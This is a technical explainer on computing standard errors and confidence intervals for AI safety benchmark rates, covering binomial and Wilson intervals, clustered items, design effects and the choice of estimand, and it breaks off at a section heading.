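# Standard errors for AI safety benchmark rates when test items are clustered: M-estimation and the sandwich variance

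## Safety rates and how their error bars are usually computed

A safety benchmark is a set of test prompts or tasks that evaluators give an AI model to measure how often it behaves unsafely. The result is usually a rate, such as the share of harmful requests that the model refuses. Developers publish these rates in system cards, the reports that accompany a model's release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, for instance, covers tests of safeguards, user wellbeing, honesty and the model's safety when it works as an agent. According to Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), these rates inform decisions about whether a model is ready to deploy, which safeguards ship with it and what the next round of safety training should address. When Anthropic calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means that the model scored better on a set of evaluations.

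Benchmark writers choose a few hundred or a few thousand prompts from the many more they could have written, and a different choice would have given a somewhat different rate. An error bar shows how much the rate would vary from one choice to another. The usual calculation treats every scored response as independent. But benchmark prompts often come in families (one template filled in fifty ways, one scenario with small variations), and a model that fails on one prompt in a family may well fail on the others. The usual error bar is then too narrow. The standard correction, the sandwich variance, changes one step of the usual calculation.

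### From item to rate

An item is one test prompt or task. The evaluator sends it to the model one or more times and gets a response each time. A judge, which may be a person, a classifier or another language model, labels each response as safe or unsafe. The safety rate is the average of these labels, with the outcome of interest coded as 1 and anything else as 0. Anthropic's engineers describe evaluations in general the same way, as giving a system an input and applying grading logic to its output.

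The judge is now often a language model, because human labelling is slow. The *Scoring Policy* page in the documentation for Inspect, an open-source evaluation framework from the UK AI Security Institute, describes such a grader as part of the measuring instrument, which can fail to produce a score. Inspect can mark a response as unscored, which keeps it in the log but excludes it from the metrics. The denominator of a published rate can therefore be smaller than the number of items in the benchmark.

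Evaluators also have to decide in advance what counts as a failure, and a model can fail in two opposite directions. Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation* asks researchers to measure both harm and over-refusal, which means refusing acceptable requests. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) notes that the 250 safe prompts in the XSTest benchmark measure over-refusal, not whether a model can be led to produce harm. A model that refuses 20 of these prompts has a refusal rate of 8%, and lower is better. The same rate on a set of harmful prompts would be alarming, so readers need to know which outcome a rate counts and on what kind of item.

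The other common rate is the attack success rate, the share of attempts to get harmful output that succeed. Kumarappan and Mujoo (2025), in *Automating Deception*, tested seven models on 1,000 scenarios about illegal activities and 500 about offensive content. They define the attack success rate as the percentage of responses that count as successful attacks after people review the uncertain cases. With the conversation history included, GPT-4o Mini had a rate of 33.5% on the illegal-activity scenarios, or 335 out of 1,000. Their judge, also a language model, agreed with human annotators 98.0% of the time, but its precision was 0.89, meaning that human annotators disagreed with about one in nine of the successes it flagged. The usual error bar is calculated as if every label were correct.

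### The binomial standard error

Suppose the $n$ items are a random draw from a large population of prompts, and let $p$ be the share of that population on which the model would show the outcome. The benchmark gives an estimate of $p$, written $\hat p$. The standard error is the standard deviation of $\hat p$ over repetitions of the sampling that produced it. An evaluator computes a 95% confidence interval from the data, using a procedure whose intervals should contain $p$ in 95% of those repetitions. Coverage is the share of repetitions in which they actually do. A procedure labeled "95%" can have a coverage of 80%, and the evaluator cannot detect this from a single set of results.

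The formula for the standard error takes a few lines. Let $Y_i$ be 1 if item $i$ shows the outcome and 0 if not. Since $Y_i^2 = Y_i$, the mean of $Y_i^2$ is also $p$, and the variance of a single label is $p - p^2 = p(1-p)$. The estimate is the average of the labels, so its variance is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat p)=\frac{1}{n^2}\Big[\sum_{i}\operatorname{Var}(Y_i)+\sum_{i\neq j}\operatorname{Cov}(Y_i,Y_j)\Big].$$

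The first sum is $n\,p(1-p)$. The second adds up the covariances, which measure how far the labels of two items move together. If the items are independent, every covariance is zero and the second sum disappears. This is where independence enters. What remains is $p(1-p)/n$, and the square root, with $\hat p$ in place of the unknown $p$, is the binomial standard error:

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}.$$

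For large $n$, $\hat p$ is roughly normal by the central limit theorem, so the usual 95% interval is $\hat p \pm 1.96$ standard errors. For 335 successes in 1,000, the standard error is 1.49 percentage points and the interval runs from 30.6% to 36.4%.

Even a weak dependence between items can increase the variance substantially, because the second sum has so many terms. The 1,000 scenarios fall into 100 categories of ten. Suppose, for illustration, that two labels from the same category have a correlation of 0.1 and that labels from different categories have none. Each scenario shares its category with nine others, so there are 9,000 covariance terms of $0.1\,p(1-p)$ each. They add $900\,p(1-p)$ to the $1{,}000\,p(1-p)$ of the first sum. The variance nearly doubles, the standard error rises from 1.49 points to 2.06, and a nominal 95% interval based on the smaller standard error has a coverage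 of about 84.5%. A correlation of 0.1 is too small for anyone to notice by reading the responses.

### What the Wilson interval repairs

The ordinary interval is also unreliable when failures are rare, even when items are independent. In the same experiment, Gemini 2.5 Flash failed on 2 of the 1,000 illegal-activity scenarios. The standard error is 0.14 percentage points and the interval runs from −0.08% to 0.48%, which includes impossible negative rates. The model did not fail on any of the 500 offensive-content scenarios, so the formula gives a standard error of zero, even though 500 prompts cannot prove that the model never fails.

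Both absurdities come from putting $\hat p$ into the variance: when the estimate is close to zero, so is its apparent uncertainty. The Wilson interval avoids this step. It keeps every candidate value $p$ that the data do not rule out, and it works out the standard error at the candidate instead of at the estimate. The condition is $|\hat p-p|\le z\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, with $z=1.96$ for 95%. Squaring both sides gives a quadratic in $p$, whose two roots are the ends of the interval:

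$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\;\pm\; z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}.$$

The Wilson interval is 0.05% to 0.73% for 2 failures in 1,000, and 0% to 0.76% for no failures in 500. Inspect's *Scoring Metrics* recommends it for any binary score because its bounds stay between 0 and 1 and it remains well calibrated for small samples and for rates near 0 or 1.

The Wilson interval does not account for dependence between results. The condition it is derived from uses $p(1-p)/n$, which is the variance when all the covariances are zero. If we replace each of the 1,000 results with five copies, 2 failures in 1,000 become 10 in 5,000. This adds no information about the model, but the interval shrinks to between 0.11% and 0.37%.

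### What current tools and papers report

Public benchmarks are small enough that their error bars limit what a reader can conclude. Kaur calculated that AdvBench, with 520 prompts, has a 22.6% chance of detecting a halving of a 1% harm rate, and that HarmBench, with 400, has an 18.7% chance. These figures assume independent prompts, so the true chances are probably lower.

Official guidance addresses this mostly as a matter of planning. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) gives outside evaluators the shared advice of nine countries and the European Union. It says that the number of items affects statistical power and that the choice of items and trials has to balance power against budget. It also recommends diverse items so that shared quirks do not sway the result, which is the dependence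 problem. But the document is mainly about capability tests and does not cover the interpretation of results. It also excludes refusal testing and evaluations of how a model tends to behave, which together account for most safety rates.

Software defaults probably influence practice more than guidance does. Inspect's *Best Practices for Evaluations* gives accuracy and the standard error as the minimum metrics for a binary outcome, and most of Inspect's built-in scorers already report both. The standard error comes from the central limit theorem. For scores of 0 and 1, this is the binomial formula, apart from a trivial difference between $n$ and $n-1$.

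Inspect's standard error function returns a clustered standard error if the evaluator names a field in the items' metadata, such as the category or the template, as the cluster variable. It does not cluster by default, and the scorers come with the plain version built in, so anyone who wants the clustered version has to override the metrics for the task. Many people probably never do. The general confidence interval takes the same option and then bases its degrees of freedom on the number of clusters.

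The Wilson interval in Inspect also has a clustered form. It replaces $n$ with an effective sample size, $\hat p(1-\hat p)/\hat v$, capped at $n$, where $\hat v$ is the clustered variance of the rate. This is a sensible fix for the gap described above, but it fails when the observed rate is exactly 0 or 1. The effective sample size then has no usable estimate, so the function uses $n$ instead. A developer who asks for a clustered interval and observes no failures therefore gets an interval computed as if all items were independent.

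If an evaluator runs each item several times, Inspect by default averages the scores for each item before it computes anything else, so $n$ is still the number of items. If the evaluator turns this averaging off, the formula counts five answers to one prompt as if they came from five different prompts.

The choice of $n$ can greatly change the standard error in a large study. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, collected 13,800 evaluation records from 100 prompts and six models. For a rate of 50% over all the records, the binomial standard error is 0.43 percentage points if $n$ is 13,800 and 5 points, nearly twelve times as large, if $n$ is 100. The correct standard error normally lies between these two values, depending on how strongly the outcomes for the same prompt are correlated.

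Sometimes no single $n$ is right for the binomial formula, as when a rate is averaged over test sets of different sizes. Kumarappan and Mujoo report 95% confidence intervals in an appendix and each model's average attack success rate in their main table. For GPT-4o Mini this average is 65.45%, the plain mean of 33.5% on the illegal-activity scenarios and 97.4% on the offensive-content ones. Pooling the 1,500 scenarios gives 54.8% instead, because the first set is twice as large. Putting 65.45% and 1,500 into the binomial formula gives a standard error of 1.23 points. The correct value is 0.83 points, which comes from treating the two rates as independent, each with its own binomial error. The formula happens to overstate the standard error here, but it could understate it in other cases.

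### What developers disclose

Readers could redo all of these calculations if developers published the counts, but they mostly don't. Kaur reviewed nine safety disclosures from developers of frontier models and found only one reported outcome with an exact numerator and denominator for a binary harm rate. None of the nine disclosures reported how the items were grouped or how strongly results within a group agreed. Kaur calls the review preliminary, and nine documents are a small sample, but the omissions are hard to explain because developers have these numbers when they run the evaluations.

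The one complete endpoint is in Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, a model from 2023. On 328 held-out prompts, the model gave a response that scored as more harmful than a fixed refusal in exactly four cases, a rate of 1.2%. The standard formulas give these 95% intervals:

| Formula | Interval for 4 of 328 |
|---|---|
| Estimate ± 1.96 standard errors | 0.03% to 2.41% |
| Wilson | 0.48% to 3.09% |
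| Exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) | 0.33% to 3.09% |

Kaur reports the exact interval, which uses binomial probabilities instead of a normal approximation. All three intervals treat the 328 prompts as independent.

Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, so the judge scored 1,640 responses, but the numerator counts prompts. Kaur argues that the rate per response is the one that matters for a claim about deployment, since users receive responses. That rate can't be calculated from the card. If one harmful response was enough to flag a prompt, there could be anywhere from 4 to 20 harmful responses, for a rate between 0.24% and 1.22%. The card also reports that the model failed in about half of its samples in one of the flagged cases, which Kaur reads as a description of correlation within a cluster.

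Kaur thinks developers could resolve the ambiguity without extra effort by stating the unit of analysis and either the effective sample size or the intraclass correlation, which is the correlation between two observations from the same cluster. That is a little optimistic, because they would still be leaving out the number of harmful responses. The paper's full reporting template does include this number, counted in the same unit as $n$, as well as the number of responses per prompt.

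Kaur's template also rules out putting an effective sample size into the exact binomial interval, because that interval is defined for a whole number of independent trials and an effective sample size is generally a fraction. Kaur instead asks for the exact interval on the raw counts, alongside a second interval from a method that models the dependence directly. The objection has less force against Inspect's clustered Wilson interval, which resembles this shortcut, because the Wilson formula can be computed with a fractional $n$ and is already an approximation.

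## Which population a safety rate describes

A standard error describes how much an estimate would vary if the test were repeated, so it is defined only once we specify what counts as a repetition. Suppose a model complies with 12% of 300 harmful prompts. The evaluator could repeat the test by sending the same 300 prompts again and collecting new responses, or by writing 300 new prompts of the same kind. The rate varies more when the prompts change too, so the standard error is larger. The correct standard error depends on the estimand, the quantity that the rate is meant to estimate.

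### Three quantities behind one number

A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so it may refuse a prompt on one attempt and comply on the next. Let $x_i$ be the probability that the model shows the outcome on item $i$. The fixed-set rate is the average of $x_i$ over the $n$ items in the benchmark. The population rate, $p$, is the average over a wider population that the items could have come from. The deployment rate is the average over the requests that users send to the deployed model. The 12% above may be used to estimate any of these rates, but its error is different for each.

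*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes the first two as "benchmark accuracy" and "generalized accuracy". The report is about capability tests, but the distinction also applies to refusals and harmful answers. The choice can change a conclusion, because some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, according to NIST's summary of the work, *New Report*.

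In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that an evaluator reporting an attack success rate should state what counts as a success, which distribution of harmful requests the test represents, and under what conditions the attacker works. They argue that most studies go straight from a loose idea of safety to a dataset and a judge without stating the estimand.

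The conditions include how the evaluator combines repeated attempts. If $x$, an item's probability of showing the outcome on one attempt, is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across items, half of all responses show the outcome, but 83% of items show it at least once in five attempts. Both figures are correct. They differ because they measure different quantities, which a standard error does not account for.

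### How the variance splits

Suppose the evaluator draws $n$ items independently and collects $K$ responses to each. The average label for an item varies for two reasons. Items differ in their $x$, and for a given item the responses vary around $x$ with variance $\sigma^2 = x(1-x)$, which averaging over $K$ responses divides by $K$. The law of total variance says that the two parts add up, so the variance of the overall rate is

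$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(x)+\mathbb{E}[\sigma^2]/K}{n}.$$

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives this split for language model evaluations. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls the two parts data noise and prediction noise. If the estimand is the fixed-set rate, every repetition of the evaluation uses the same items, so differences between items cause no error. Only $\mathbb{E}[\sigma^2]/(nK)$ remains, where the expectation is the mean over the benchmark's items.

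Miller works an example in which $x$ is uniform between 0 and 1. Then $\operatorname{Var}(x)$ is 1/12 and $\mathbb{E}[\sigma^2]$ is 1/6. With 300 items, the standard errors in percentage points are:

| Responses per item | Population rate | Fixed-set rate | Binomial formula on all responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9 | 2.4 | 2.9 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| 20 | 1.7 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Unlimited | 1.7 | 0 | 0 |

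With one response per item, the binomial formula agrees with the population column because $\operatorname{Var}(x)+\mathbb{E}[x(1-x)]$ always equals $p(1-p)$. The usual error bar therefore already refers to a wider population, even if the person reporting it didn't intend that. An evaluator who cares only about these 300 items could justify a smaller error bar, but can't compute it from one response per item, because a single 0 or 1 doesn't show how much responses to that item vary. With $K \ge 2$ responses per item, the average of $\frac{K}{K-1}\hat x_i(1-\hat x_i)$ over the items estimates $\mathbb{E}[\sigma^2]$, where $\hat x_i$ is the observed share for item $i$.

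With five responses per item, the binomial formula on all 1,500 responses is wrong for both estimands. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, found the same on real data. They ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems and computed an interval that treats each model's 495 results as independent. For the median model, this interval was about half the correct width for new problems and about twice the correct width for the fixed set. On average, the models either passed all five runs or failed all five on 79.7% of the problems. Because results on the same problem usually agreed, five runs added little information about other problems, and the score on these 99 problems varied little from run to run.

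That pattern also limits how much repetition can improve precision. In Miller's uniform example, unlimited responses per question would cut the variance of the population estimate by two thirds. On the programming problems, unlimited runs would narrow the median model's interval by only 14%. Zhou and colleagues used a low sampling temperature, which makes responses less random, and warn that the figure could be higher at other settings.

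In the extreme case, a model always fails on half the items and never on the rest. The fixed-set rate is then 50% on every run, with no sampling error, as Ye (2026) points out in *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation*. With 300 items, the standard error for the population rate is still 2.9 points. A safety benchmark would be close to this case if a model refused some prompts every time and answered the rest every time, and an evaluator who reran it would see almost no noise.

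### The case for a wider population

The argument for using the larger standard error has three premises. The first is that people quote safety rates to draw conclusions about prompts outside the benchmark. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of two jailbreaks (techniques for getting past a model's safeguards), one that succeeds in 65% of attempts and one that succeeds in 40%. Anyone who calls the first jailbreak better goes beyond describing those attempts and makes an inference about attempts nobody has made. A developer who calls a new model safer than its predecessor makes the same kind of inference.

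Wang thinks the fixed set is the right target only when the questions themselves matter, as in a driving test whose questions are public or a list of important open problems. Ye accepts it in more cases, including the comparison of two models on the same problems. In safety work, a company might keep the 300 prompts that caused trouble last year and want to know whether the new model still fails on them. When two models are compared on the same items, whether those items are the right target depends on the conclusion. The fixed-set standard error is enough to conclude that model A fails less often on this benchmark. A claim that model A is safer needs a standard error that also includes how the difference between the models could change with the prompts.

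The next premise is that a wider population exists. Miller imagines a "hypothetical, infinite, unseen" super-population of questions. Keller and colleagues describe it as all potential test items similar to those in the benchmark. This description is slightly circular, since the items define the population they are supposed to represent, and two readers could disagree about what counts as similar. Chouldechova and colleagues want evaluators to state the distribution of harmful requests in advance, which is harder to write down but leaves less room for argument afterwards.

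Finally, the items have to behave like random draws from that population, either individually or in independent groups. This assumption lets us calculate a standard error from the differences between items. Some benchmark papers now make it explicitly. *L2-Bench* (2026), which tests how well models can support language teaching, treats its 1,000 tasks as draws from a hypothetical super-population and splits the standard error into a part for the choice of tasks and a part for the three scored runs of each task.

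### Items that nobody drew at random

Benchmark developers write or select their prompts rather than sampling them from a population. Zhou and colleagues concede this about their own study, which used the 100 most recent public problems from a programming site, with one later dropped because of missing responses. These were all the problems from one period, not a random sample. They call the super-population reading an idealisation and also report results for the fixed set.

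If a safety benchmark includes only prompts that broke earlier models, its rate describes unusually difficult prompts and is a biased estimate of the rate for harmful prompts in general. Adding more prompts of the same kind will narrow the error bar but won't reduce the bias.

Writing prompts deliberately instead of drawing them at random can raise or lower the true standard error. If authors cover thirty topics evenly, the rate will probably vary less from one attempt to the next than it would with random draws, so the simple formula overstates the error. Rewording ten ideas into 300 prompts makes the rate vary more, and the formula then understates the error. Clustering corrects that understatement.

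The objection does not apply to a narrower population, which consists of the prompts that the same process would produce if it ran again with the same instructions, similar authors and the same filters. A developer could repeat the process by commissioning a second set of prompts from the same brief, then check whether the two rates differ by about as much as the standard error predicts. The rate then describes "prompts written to this brief", not "harmful prompts" in general. Treating the existing prompts as the whole population avoids the sampling assumption and gives a smaller error bar, but that error bar supports no conclusion about any other prompt.

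### Why the sampling decides whether to cluster

When the population is wider than the item set, the evaluator has to decide whether to treat templates or scenarios as clusters. Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2022) argue in *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* that the need to cluster depends on how the researcher sampled the units and assigned treatments to them. The common approach is to use the clustered formula if results from the same template are correlated. In their view this is a mistake, because correlated residuals (the gaps between observations and their predicted values) are not enough to determine whether clustering is needed.

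Their simplest example is an average from a random sample of people. People in the same region have similar outcomes, so the clustered standard error is larger than the ordinary one. The ordinary one is still correct, because the covariance terms in the binomial derivation are defined over repeated sampling. If the researcher draws each person separately from the whole population, the seventh and eighth people may share a region in one sample and not in the next, and the seventh person's outcome gives no information about the eighth's. If the researcher first draws a few regions and then takes many people from each, everyone from one region depends on the same draw, so the covariance is positive.

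For a benchmark, suppose the authors take $C$ templates, a share $q$ of all the templates of interest, and write $m$ prompts from each. Let $\sigma_b^2$ be the variance of the failure rate between templates and $\sigma_w^2$ the variance of a single label within a template. With one response per prompt, a standard result from survey sampling gives approximately

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat p)=(1-q)\,\frac{\sigma_b^2}{C}+\frac{\sigma_w^2}{Cm}.$$

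If the benchmark contains every template of interest, $q$ is 1 and the differences between templates add nothing to the standard error, because a repetition would use the same templates. If the templates are a few of many, $q$ is close to 0 and the standard error includes those differences almost in full.

The same results can have different standard errors depending on which population the rate describes. Kumarappan and Mujoo's 1,000 illegal-activity scenarios fall into 100 categories of ten. With the earlier illustrative correlation of 0.1 within a category, the standard error was 2.06 points. That figure is correct if the 100 categories are a small sample of the kinds of illegal activity that matter. If they are the complete list, the standard error is 1.42 points, slightly below the binomial 1.49, because every repetition has the same balance of categories. If they are 80% of the list,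 it is 1.57 points.

Nobody can learn $q$ from the results either. Abadie and colleagues stress that its value has to come from outside the sample. They also show that clustering just to be safe can make the standard error much too large. In US census data on 2.6 million people, they estimated the effect of college attendance on earnings, with the states, Puerto Rico and the District of Columbia as 52 clusters. The clustered standard error was 0.0269, about 23 times the ordinary one. Because the data included all 52 clusters, they also applied a method they had developed for that situation, which gave 0.0035.

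Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested both situations on capability benchmarks. GSM-Symbolic generates maths problems by filling templates with new details. When Qiu drew 100 problems from 100 templates, the standard deviation of the score over repeated draws was 2.7 points. With ten problems from each of ten templates, it was 9.2 points, and the usual 95% interval contained the score for the whole pool only 51% of the time. SWE-bench Verified has programming tasks from 12 software repositories, ten of which have at least five tasks. A sample of five tasks from each of eight of those ten included most of the clusters, so clustering did not increase the standard deviation, which was 4% smaller than for 40 tasks drawn at random.

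Safety benchmarks usually need both treatments at once. The categories in a developer's usage policy can be a complete list, in which case there is no reason to treat them as a random sample. A list of attack templates is almost never complete, since an attacker can always think of another wording. For most claims about jailbreaks, $q$ is therefore close to 0 for templates even when it is 1 for policy categories.

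If the estimand is the fixed-set rate, the standard error doesn't need to account for clustering by template. Only the model's responses change between repetitions, and these are independent, even for nearly identical prompts, if the evaluator sends each prompt in a fresh conversation.

When an evaluation compares conditions, the need to cluster also depends on how the conditions are assigned. Suppose a developer compares two system prompts, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation, and tests each template with only one of them. All the items from a difficult template then count against the same system prompt, so the comparison needs clustering by template even if the developer drew the items one by one. Abadie and colleagues make this argument for treatments given to whole villages. Randomly assigning a system prompt to each item separately removes this reason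 to cluster.

### Weighting items or weighting clusters

Clusters of different sizes raise a question about the rate itself, before any question about its error. Take a benchmark of 100 harmful prompts from three templates:

| Template | Prompts | Harmful answers | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 4 | 5% |
| B | 10 | 5 | 50% |
| C | 10 | 6 | 60% |

Weighting items equally gives 15 out of 100, or 15%, which is the chance of a harmful answer to a prompt picked at random from the benchmark. Weighting templates equally gives the average of 5%, 50% and 60%, or 38.3%, which is the chance of a harmful answer if one first picks a template at random and then picks a random prompt from it.

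The item-weighted rate minus the cluster-weighted rate is $\operatorname{Cov}(m_c,p_c)/\bar m$, where $m_c$ is the size of cluster $c$, $p_c$ is its rate and $\bar m$ is the average cluster size. The two rates are equal when $m_c$ and $p_c$ are uncorrelated across clusters. Here the largest template is also the easiest for the model to handle safely, so item weighting gives the lower rate.

Neither weighting is correct in general. Item weighting is justified if template A has 80 prompts because requests like it are common. If it has 80 because its blanks were easy to fill in, equal template weights are easier to defend, since item weighting would make the measured safety rate depend on which prompts were convenient to write.

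The choice also matters in real data. On SWE-bench Verified, Qiu found that picking repositories with equal probability and averaging the sampled tasks gave scores about 3 to 4 points below the rate over all 500 tasks. The two averages for GPT-4o Mini in Kumarappan and Mujoo's results differ for the same reason. An evaluator who switches weightings changes the estimand and needs a new standard error.

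### From test prompts to deployment

If a developer knew how often each kind of request occurs in use, those shares would be the right weights for the deployment rate. The weights can make a large difference. Suppose a model complies with 12% of harmful prompts of some kind, one request in 2,000 is of that kind, and no other request leads to harm. The deployment rate is then 0.006%. For someone who sends only requests of that kind, the relevant rate is still 12%.

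Weights can't correct for requests that the benchmark does not contain. Kaur shows that even a perfect result puts no upper limit on the deployment rate without some assumption that links the test prompts to real use. For example, a model that gives harmful answers only in a language missing from the benchmark would pass the test with any number of prompts. If most users write in that language, most of the model's answers in deployment could be harmful. The standard error covers only the variation from drawing test prompts, and the difference between those prompts and the ones users send stays the same as $n$ grows.

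Kaur also compared the AdvBench and HarmBench prompts with 9,089 real user queries, using one similarity measure based on word frequencies and another based on a neural network's representation of each sentence. Benchmark prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 to 0.19 with one another and less than 0.06 with the queries. As Kaur notes, this is weak evidence against the benchmarks, which are meant to imitate attackers, not ordinary users. Kaur knows of no large public collection of attack traffic, so it is unknown whether the prompts resemble real attacks. Kaur thinks building such a collection is more urgent than enlarging the existing benchmarks.

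## How strongly test items depend on one another

When a safety rate is meant to cover templates beyond those in the benchmark, items from the same template are usually dependent, and the binomial standard error is too small. How much too small it is depends on how many items share a template and how strongly their results agree.

### From a correlation to an effective sample size

Let $\rho$ be the intraclass correlation between the labels of two items from one cluster. Take $C$ independent clusters of $m$ items each, so that $n = Cm$. In the variance of the rate, every item contributes its own variance, $p(1-p)$. Every item also has $m-1$ partners in its cluster and a covariance of $\rho\,p(1-p)$ with each of them. Items from different clusters have no covariance. The sum is

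$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat p)=\frac{1}{n^2}\Big[n\,p(1-p)+n(m-1)\rho\,p(1-p)\Big]=\frac{p(1-p)}{n}\Big[1+(m-1)\rho\Big].$$

The last bracket is the design effect, the true variance divided by the variance under independence. Clustering multiplies the standard error by the square root of the design effect. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) takes the formula from survey statistics and gives an example in which a design effect of 1.5 makes a confidence interval about 22% wider. Dividing $n$ by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent items that would produce the same variance.

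Large clusters inflate the variance substantially even when the correlation is weak. With $\rho = 0.1$, clusters of ten nearly double the variance, as in the earlier example. For clusters of 25, Kaur assumes the same correlation, without measuring it, and calculates a design effect of 3.4, which leaves an effective sample size of 29% of $n$. For a fixed number of clusters $C$, the effective sample size cannot exceed $C/\rho$. Thirty templates with $\rho = 0.2$ give an effective sample size of 107 with ten prompts each, and at most 150 even with ten thousand prompts each.

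*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) solves the same formula for the number of observations a study would need from a single cluster. With $\rho = 0.1$, nine observations are equivalent to five independent ones and 81 are equivalent to nine independent ones, and the equivalent number stays below ten however many observations the study collects from that cluster.

When clusters differ in size, the number of dependent pairs is $\sum_c m_c(m_c-1)$, so the $m$ in the design effect becomes $\sum_c m_c^2/n$. This is larger than the mean cluster size because the large clusters contain most of the items. For the earlier benchmark with templates of 80, 10 and 10 prompts, this value is 66 and the mean is 33. With $\rho = 0.1$, the design effect is 7.5. Many people use the mean size in the formula instead, which would give 4.2.

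### Why a shared difficulty is enough

Items can be dependent even if no response influences another. Suppose the evaluator sends every prompt in a fresh conversation, template $c$ has its own rate $p_c$, and the labels are independent once we know that rate. Two labels from one template still tend to agree, because both come from the same high or low $p_c$. Their covariance is the variance of $p_c$ across templates, so

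$$\rho=\frac{\operatorname{Var}(p_c)}{p(1-p)}.$$

*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) models clustered questions with one parameter that controls how close the clusters' success rates are to the overall rate. If the rates follow a beta distribution whose two parameters sum to $d$, the correlation between results on two questions in the same cluster is $\rho = 1/(d+1)$.

Fairly ordinary differences between templates produce enough correlation to matter. Suppose a model refuses every harmful prompt from half of the templates and 80% of the prompts from the other half. The overall refusal rate is 90%, the variance of $p_c$ is 0.01, and $\rho$ is $0.01/0.09$, or 0.11. With 20 prompts per template, the design effect is 3.1. The correlation can also be this high when failures are rare. If a model gives harmful answers to 20% of the prompts from a tenth of the templates and to none of the other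 prompts, its overall rate of harmful answers is 2% and $\rho$ is 0.18.

### Estimating the correlation

The variance of the observed template rates overstates $\operatorname{Var}(p_c)$, because a rate based on ten prompts varies by chance even when every template is equally difficult. Analysis of variance removes this chance component. Let MSB be $m$ times the sample variance of the cluster rates, and MSW the pooled variance of the labels within clusters. On average, MSW equals the within-cluster variance $\sigma_w^2$, and MSB equals $\sigma_w^2+m\sigma_b^2$, where $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance between clusters. Solving for the two variances gives the estimator

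$$\hat\rho=\frac{\text{MSB}-\text{MSW}}{\text{MSB}+(m-1)\,\text{MSW}}.$$

*Brittlebench* (2026), which tests how sensitive models are to prompt changes, uses this kind of decomposition, with altered versions of each question nested within that question.

Suppose ten templates with ten prompts each produce 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4 and 4 harmful answers, for an overall rate of 20%. The template rates range from 0% to 40% and have a variance of 0.022, but independent labels alone would give a variance of about 0.016. MSB is 0.222, MSW is 0.156 and $\hat\rho$ is 0.04, for a design effect of 1.4. An evaluator who estimated $\rho$ by dividing the raw variance of the template rates by $p(1-p)$ would get 0.14 and a design effect of 2.25.

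The estimate is also imprecise because there are so few templates. The usual large-sample formula gives $\hat\rho$ a standard error of about 0.065, though this figure is rough because the formula assumes normal data. The true correlation could easily be zero or 0.15.

The estimate is negative whenever MSB is smaller than MSW, which often happens by chance if the true correlation is close to zero. The true correlation can also be negative, but never below $-1/(m-1)$, where the design effect reaches zero. The formula with $\operatorname{Var}(p_c)$ rules out a negative correlation only because it assumes independent labels within a template.

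Benchmarks that deliberately balance their items can break that assumption. *BanglaBBQ* (2026), a test of social bias in the Bangladeshi context, includes four items per template whose text makes the answer clear. In two of them, the correct answer is the person the stereotype targets, and in the other two it is the other person. A model that always names the targeted person gets two of the four right on every template. Its accuracy on these items is 50% whichever templates are used, so $\rho$ is $-1/3$, the sampling variance is zero, and the binomial formula would overstate the standard error.

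### Where the clusters come from

Shared templates are the most visible source of dependence between test items. *BBQ* (2021), the English-language predecessor of *BanglaBBQ*, fills slots in hand-written templates with labels for groups of people to produce 58,492 examples. *BanglaBBQ* expands each template into eight items by combining two versions of the context, two questions and two orders of the answer options. A model that misreads the situation in a template may get several of the eight items wrong for the same reason.

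Paraphrases and translations produce groups of items that make the same request in different words. Other benchmarks base several tasks or questions on one scenario. *AgentHarm* (2024), which tests whether AI agents carry out harmful multi-step requests, has 440 tasks built from 110 base behaviours, an average of four tasks per behaviour. An agent that agrees to forge a document under one description will probably agree under another.

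Repeated responses to one prompt also form a cluster, as do repeated ratings of one response by the same judge. Kaur adds the case of an expert who attacks a model interactively, choosing each prompt in light of the previous answer. Kaur counts a hundred prompts in one such campaign as one trial, so counting each prompt separately would inflate $n$ a hundredfold. On this view, an independent repetition would mean starting again with a different operator or random seed and no shared information.

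### The same responses, different correlations

The estimand determines whether repeated answers to one prompt count as dependent. It also determines which differences belong in $\rho$.

*Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name individual people in their answers, has 2,400 responses, an average of 20 per prompt, with a within-prompt correlation of 0.258. This clustering gives the overall rate a design effect of 5.90 and an effective sample size of 407. But it makes comparisons between models more precise, because all the models answer the same prompts. A prompt that makes naming unlikely lowers every model's rate, so its effect largely cancels out of the difference. Multiplying the variance of that difference by 5.90 would increase it when it should be reduced.

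If each prompt belongs to only one of the groups being compared, such as languages, the variation between prompts has to be measured within each group. The study found a design effect of 3.83 when it measured this variation separately for each language, and 5.35 when it pooled the languages first. The pooled figure is wrong for comparing languages because it counts the difference between them, which is the effect under study, as random variation between prompts.

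### Measured values

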